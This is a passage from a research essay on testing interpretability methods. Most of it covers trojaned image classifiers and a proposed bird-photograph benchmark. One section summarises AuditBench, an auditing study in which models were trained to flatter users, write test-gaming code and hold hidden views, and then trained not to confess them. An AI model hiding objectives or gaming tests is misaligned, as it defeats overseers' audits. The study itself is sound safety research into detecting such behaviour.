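One of the two entries used concept vectors from *TextCAVs* (2024), which turns a concept's name into a vector using CLIP and so needs no example photographs. It then measures how sensitive a class score is to that vector, much as TCAV does. To find the triggers automatically, the entry looked for concepts that affected the trojaned network more than they affected an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The result is impressive for a concept method, although four triggers in one network are a small sample. The comparison also requires a similar network without the flaw, which the engineer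 at the casting factory would not have.

A planted trigger creates a known link between an input and an output, but the direction in the activations that represents "fork" is still unknown. The test can therefore show that a method led someone to the right answer, but not that the method found the right direction.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

In a 2025 audit, Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how models are scored during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). Such an audit is hard to repeat because the teams know the answer afterwards.

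AuditBench uses an AI agent as the investigator, so researchers can run the same audit many times. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One version flatters the user, another is quietly sceptical of AI regulation, and another writes code that only passes the given tests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations and by training on invented documents that describe it. They then trained each of these models not to confess, once with each of two methods, which gives 56 models.

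The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up chats in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
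| A second model writes varied openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. SAEs helped little on any type of model, except in individual cases. For one version of the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without a tool and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE's active latents included some for AI governance and regulation. With each of two tools that don't use the model's internals, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

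These results don't show that the SAEs missed the relevant concepts. On the model that writes code to pass the given tests, the SAE picked out latents for the format of programming problems, which is a useful clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for the specific behaviour. The success rate therefore measures the tool and the investigator together, and a more capable investigator might do better with the same latents. The company Goodfire had released the SAEs for the original Llama model before Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours, so the SAEs may have had no latent for something the model learned later.

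### Do planted features resemble learned ones?

Casper and colleagues warn that planting a trojan tends to link trigger and output unusually strongly, so trojans may be much easier to find than ordinary flaws. Their results suggest that other factors also affect how easy a trojan is to find. The style triggers worked at least 82% of the time, but no method reliably helped people find them. The natural-object triggers worked less than half the time, yet two contest entries found all four of the secret ones. Objects are probably easier to draw and name than styles.

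The natural objects are also the most realistic of the three types. A network trained on ordinary photographs will learn to associate forks with food, much as this one learned to associate them with cicadas. But plates and tables in the same photographs give the ordinary association far more support. An extraction method might merge all of these into one "meal" concept, a difficulty the cicada trigger doesn't create.

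Training a behaviour into a language model can leave traces that reveal it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training on a narrow topic changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. An AI agent in that work could infer the topic by comparing activations before and after training. A behaviour that emerged gradually during ordinary training might leave no such trace.

The method of planting also has a large effect on the results. Two groups of models had the same 14 behaviours and the same original model. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest group, which had learned its behaviours from documents. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned them from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group, the investigator did worse with 9 of the 12 tools than with no tool.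 Nobody knows which group is more like a model that has developed such a behaviour by itself, so neither percentage can be used to estimate how often audits of such a model would succeed.

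## What should a realistic test include?

For a more realistic test, researchers can start from a network that had only ordinary training, with nothing planted in it, and learn as much as possible about the patterns it relies on without using the extraction method being tested. In the invented example used here, a wetland reserve has a network that sorts photographs from its cameras into 40 bird species. The staff want to know which patterns the network relies on, and researchers want to find out whether a particular extraction method can identify them.

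### The photographs and the network

The researchers use the network that the reserve trained for its own bird counts, because a network trained on a small, tidy task can often rely on one or two cues, which leaves an extraction method little to find. They also use new photographs from the same cameras and keep the natural proportions, so most herons stand in water and most geese are in flocks. A method that groups similar activations could merge a heron with the water around it, and a dataset that spread the birds evenly over all backgrounds would hide this problem.

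Ordinary photographs may not reveal that a supposed heron concept really responds to water. If 90% of the heron photographs contain water, the concept will be active in 90% of them. If researchers add 50 photographs of herons on grass and 50 of water without herons, the concept will get all 100 wrong. They should report the results on this set separately, because a combined average would depend on how many unusual photographs they added. The extraction method isn't necessarily at fault for these errors. If the network also fails to recognise herons on grass, the network itself may have merged the bird and the water.

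*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) uses an easier check, masking the background in images from CUB and two other annotated datasets. This can reveal that a model depends on the background, but the masked images are unrealistic because their backgrounds are blank.

### Drawing the masks

Before anyone runs the method, the researchers list 60 concepts, including body parts, markings, and surroundings such as reeds and wooden posts. Annotators outline them without seeing the method's output. If they saw it, they might accept its boundaries where the correct ones are unclear, which would inflate its score.

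Drawing every mask by hand is slow. In *Affordance2Action* (2026), a robotics paper, reviewers needed 4.5 seconds to check a machine-made mask of a single object, compared with about 90 seconds to draw one. They accepted 77% of the machine-made masks unchanged, which could mean that most were good or that the reviewers missed small errors. Small errors matter more in a test of location than in training data. They matter most if the mask program and the extraction method rely on the same image model, since both could then make the same mistakes.

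*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a model that outlines everything in a picture matching a phrase such as "striped cat". For its most careful test set, three people annotated each picture independently. As a compromise, they used an older program that turns clicks into outlines but never saw the new model's output.

Replacing the annotators entirely is riskier. Skirzyński and colleagues trained concept bottleneck models on photographs of skin lesions. Correcting a model's concept predictions raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8% when clinicians had labelled the concepts, but lowered it from 69.7% to 68.8% when CLIP had labelled them. The two models also differed in design, but the result is a reason not to treat automatic labels as equivalent to expert ones.

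### What the annotation costs

*Mask-guided sample selection for Semi-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2020) estimates that annotating a photograph from Pascal VOC, a collection with 20 object classes, takes 20 seconds for labels, 38 for boxes and 240 for masks, or 79 seconds per mask. In *Large-scale interactive object segmentation with human annotators* (2019), annotators who painted large objects by hand took 136 seconds per object.

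Unfamiliar concepts take longer to annotate. For specialised kinds of food and drink, which annotators often had to look up, Carion and colleagues found that outlining every instance of a concept in a picture took 236 seconds, and establishing that a concept was absent took 71 seconds. When AI models proposed and checked the masks, these times fell to 152 and 6 seconds.

These figures give a rough estimate of the annotation time for the bird test. With 100 photographs per concept, annotators have to make 6,000 concept masks, which takes 132 hours at 79 seconds each or 393 hours at 236 seconds. If two more people annotate a fifth of the photographs so that the researchers can measure disagreement, the total is 184 to 551 hours. The test also needs photographs where each concept is absent, to catch a method that marks the concept everywhere. Another 100 photographs per concept would take 118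 hours by hand or 10 hours with AI help.

The AI help is therefore most useful for absent concepts, where there is no boundary for it to influence and it cuts the time by about 92%, compared with 36% for present ones. People should still check a sample, because a model could overlook a faint wing marking. People overlook things too. Carion and colleagues' annotators who started from machine proposals in videos took 40% longer than those who started without them, but marked 9% more objects.

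### Where annotators disagree

People agree more on where an object is than on whether it is there. For the *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022), five annotators separately outlined objects in the same 186 kitchen images. When all five outlined an object, the average IoU between two annotators' masks was 90%. But for 187 of the 1,422 objects on their list (13%), some annotators drew a mask and others did not.

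Carion and colleagues found much lower agreement, with randomly chosen pairs of annotators scoring 63 out of 100. Even when they picked the best-matching pair for each picture, the score was only 77. Some phrases are vague, such as "large", and others leave an object's boundary unclear, such as whether a mirror includes its frame.

Carion and colleagues average an F1 score over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. This also penalises annotators for grouping objects differently, which doesn't matter for concepts. *Segment Anything* (2023) gives the example of two boots, which one annotator outlines together and another separately. If the boots are the same size, the joint mask has an IoU of 0.5 with each single boot. The two annotations would score 0.67 at the lowest threshold and 0 at the other nine, averaging 0.07, even though they cover the same pixels. In the bird test, the researchers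 avoid this by merging all the feet in a photograph into one "foot" mask.

Merging doesn't help with the mirror's frame, or with where a bird's neck ends. *ReferEverything* (2024) leaves uncertain areas out of the scoring, and its annotators reached an IoU of 87%. Leaving out blurred edges is sensible, but if researchers ignored a wide band around every concept, a sloppy mask would score as well as a precise one. Researchers should also publish how closely annotators agree on each concept. If two people's masks for "tail" have an IoU of 80%, a method that reaches 78% has done about as well as a person, and small differences between methods near that level mean little.

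### Which concepts does the network use?

The researchers next hide each concept in the photographs and measure how much the network's species scores change. As a control, they hide an area of the same size elsewhere in the same photograph. They count a concept as used if hiding it changes the scores more than the control does, by a margin chosen beforehand. The earlier removal experiments showed that relying on a single fill or a single removal can mislead, so they try several ways of filling the hidden area and also hide likely substitutes together, such as the beak and the shape of the head.

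Suppose this shows that the network uses 36 of the 60 concepts. Method A finds 30 of the 60, including 27 that the network uses. Method B finds 40, including 24 that the network uses.

| Question | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the annotated concepts did the method find? | 30/60 = 50% | 40/60 = 67% |
| How many of the concepts the network uses did it find? | 27/36 = 75% | 24/36 = 67% |
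| How many of the concepts it found does the network use? | 27/30 = 90% | 24/40 = 60% |

The first figure, recall against the annotations, measures how much of the annotators' list a method finds. It suits someone who wants to search the reserve's archive for photographs with reeds, whether or not the network uses reeds to name a bird. It is a poor measure of how well a method explains the network, because a method that returned exactly the 36 concepts the network uses would get only 60%. If the annotators added 20 concepts that the network ignores, method A's figure would fall from 50% to 38%.

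The reserve's staff need to know recall against the concepts the network uses, and adding ignored concepts to the list would not change this figure. Method A does better on this measure. Method B's last figure is no better than random selection would give, since the network uses 60% of the annotated concepts and 40 picked at random from the list would include 24 used ones on average.

The three unused concepts that method A found aren't necessarily errors, since activations can hold information that later layers don't use. Missing nine concepts that the network does use is a clearer failure.

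### Settings and baselines

Researchers should fix every setting, including the number of concepts, before they score anything. Holzapfel and colleagues point out that choosing the number that scores best biases a method towards concepts that people recognise. The test should instead use the method's default number or a rule that needs no masks. Researchers should also decide in advance how to treat failed runs. If a method returns no concepts, its recall for that run should be 0, because a user would have learned nothing.

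A realistic test gives simple baselines the same number of concepts as the method. Suppose a random pattern has a 1% chance of matching "beak" closely enough to count. With 30 independent patterns, the chance that at least one matches is 26%, and with 300 it is 95%. A large dictionary can therefore have high recall by luck. The researchers use random directions, an untrained network and a fixed central blob as baselines, and report how far the method exceeds each.

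### Why one network is not enough

Suppose the researchers resample the photographs many times and method A's recall of 75% typically varies by three percentage points. Ten times as many photographs would reduce this to about one point. But these figures describe one network, and the reserve will probably retrain its network next year. To predict how well the method will work on the new network, the researchers need to know how much its recall varies between networks. The seed had a large effect in the sensor experiments.

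They train four more networks and repeat the removal check on each, because each may use different concepts. The annotations stay the same, so the most expensive part of the test doesn't grow. Suppose recall on the five networks is 75%, 58%, 69%, 47% and 81%. The average $\bar{r}$ is 66% and the standard deviation $s$ is 13.6 points. With $N = 5$ networks, the 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar{r} \pm 2.78 \, \frac{s}{\sqrt{N}} = 66 \pm 17,$$

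or 49% to 83%. Someone who had tested only the first network would have reported about 75%, give or take a few points.

We can still compare two methods fairly precisely if we run both on the same networks. Suppose a third method beats method A by 6, 4, 7, 5 and 3 points on the five networks. The average lead is 5 points, with an interval of 3 to 7. The interval is this narrow because the large differences between networks affect both methods and cancel out when we subtract one score from the other.

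Training one architecture with five random seeds supports conclusions about that architecture only. A better test trains several architectures with several seeds each, and reports the results for each architecture as well as overall. Researchers can't retrain a large language model many times for a benchmark, so they have to use several existing models and limit their conclusions accordingly.

### Finding a known fault

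High recall doesn't guarantee that the method helps anyone. Suppose the reserve's staff have noticed that the network sometimes counts wooden posts in water as herons. The researchers give the method's output to people who know about birds but not about this fault, and ask them what mistakes they expect the network to make. A second group spends the same amount of time with the photographs and the network's answers but doesn't see the method's output. The method is useful if the first group finds the fault more often. The second group is necessary because simple tools beat SAEs when AI agents investigated planted behaviours.

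Tokas and colleagues tried something similar with gender bias in image captioning, which earlier studies had found using annotated data. In ten models, they hid one of 79 kinds of object at a time and measured the effect on words such as "he" and "she". In nine of the models, ties were among the 20 objects that pushed captions most towards men. Chance would put any given object there in about 2.5 models, so this result is convincing. Cakes were among the top 20 for women in seven models, which is weaker evidence. If the models' rankings were random and independent, there would be about a one in four chance of at least one of the 79 objects reaching the top 20 for women in seven or more models.

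Known faults are probably easier to find than unknown ones, since somebody has already found them without the method. A good test therefore includes some planted faults that nobody on the reserve's staff has noticed, as well as several known ones.

### Sensor recordings and text

The design needs some changes for other kinds of data. In vibration recordings from a machine, engineers can mark frequency bands as well as time steps, and can later open the machine to confirm which part was damaged. For a language model, people can mark the words that carry a concept, and attribute swaps like RAVEL's can replace a mask in the activations. The unusual cases might be texts about male nurses, and the practical task might be finding out why a model misjudges some job applications.

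### Should human concepts be the standard?

Both recall figures depend on the 60 concepts that people thought of. Schwalbe defends this kind of standard by defining a concept as something that natural language can describe. Safety engineers want to check a network against rules that people already know, such as that eyes usually belong to something that can move, and a pattern without a name can't appear in such a rule. Sinha and Zhang similarly associate human labels with greater trust and control, because users otherwise have to work out what each concept means.

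By contrast, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. It describes an experiment in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any person, and taught them to four top grandmasters. No annotator could have listed these concepts beforehand. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that researchers tend to see familiar ideas in a network. A neuron that tracks whether a review is positive may differ from what people mean by "sentiment", and calling it that makes the difference easy to overlook.

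One objection is that existing words are enough, because a longer description can replace a missing name. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but find it too clumsy for regular use. A clumsy description would often be good enough for a test, because annotators could work from it. The harder problem is that someone has to discover the pattern before anyone can describe it.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets out the middle position that people could understand a network's unfamiliar concepts given the right explanation. The chess result supports this for some concepts, at least when the learners are experts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise does not require every concept to be understandable to people, and notes that researchers have paid little attention to those that aren't.

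Whether a test should require extracted concepts to match human ones depends on its purpose. This requirement is reasonable for a method that engineers will use to check known rules, but poor for one that should reveal everything a network relies on, because unexpected discoveries would earn no credit. Even a match with a human concept may be superficial. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) draws on Freiesleben to argue that, besides being active at the right times, a feature should play the concept's role in the network's computation. The removal check in the bird test addresses part of this requirement.

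Unnamed patterns need a separate check, because otherwise any meaningless cluster could pass as a concept that people don't understand. Suppose method A also returned 12 patterns that match none of the 60 concepts. The researchers hide each pattern in turn and find that, for five of them, this changes the network's output more than the control does. They then test whether people can learn these five.

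In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), participants describe a feature in their own words, and CLIP measures how well the description fits the images that activate the feature most. This avoids a fixed list but still requires participants to put the feature into words. In a sorting task, people instead study photographs with and without the pattern, then sort new ones. If they get 85% right, compared with 50% for guessing, they have learned the pattern even if they can't name it.

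The researchers should report these five patterns separately. Adding them to the 36 would raise method A's recall to 32/41, or 78%, but they would be on the list only because method A found them. Nobody knows how many other unnamed patterns the network uses.

### Synthetic tests before and after

The realistic test takes hundreds of hours of annotation, so it makes sense to look for basic faults on synthetic data first. Holzapfel and colleagues trained all 603 of their small networks in 41 hours of GPU time, and a program supplied the masks. A method that fails on such data needs fixing before anyone pays annotators, unless the data lack something the method relies on, such as the visible outlines that ACE uses.

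Synthetic data are useful again for explaining a failure in the realistic test. Suppose most of the nine used concepts that method A missed are small, faint markings on the wings. The method could have missed them because they are small, because they are faint, or because they always appear with a wing. Researchers can't separate these explanations using the photographs, but they can write a program that draws birds whose markings vary independently in size, contrast and position. If size turns out to be the cause, they can enlarge the wings in the reserve's photographs and see whether the method then finds the markings.
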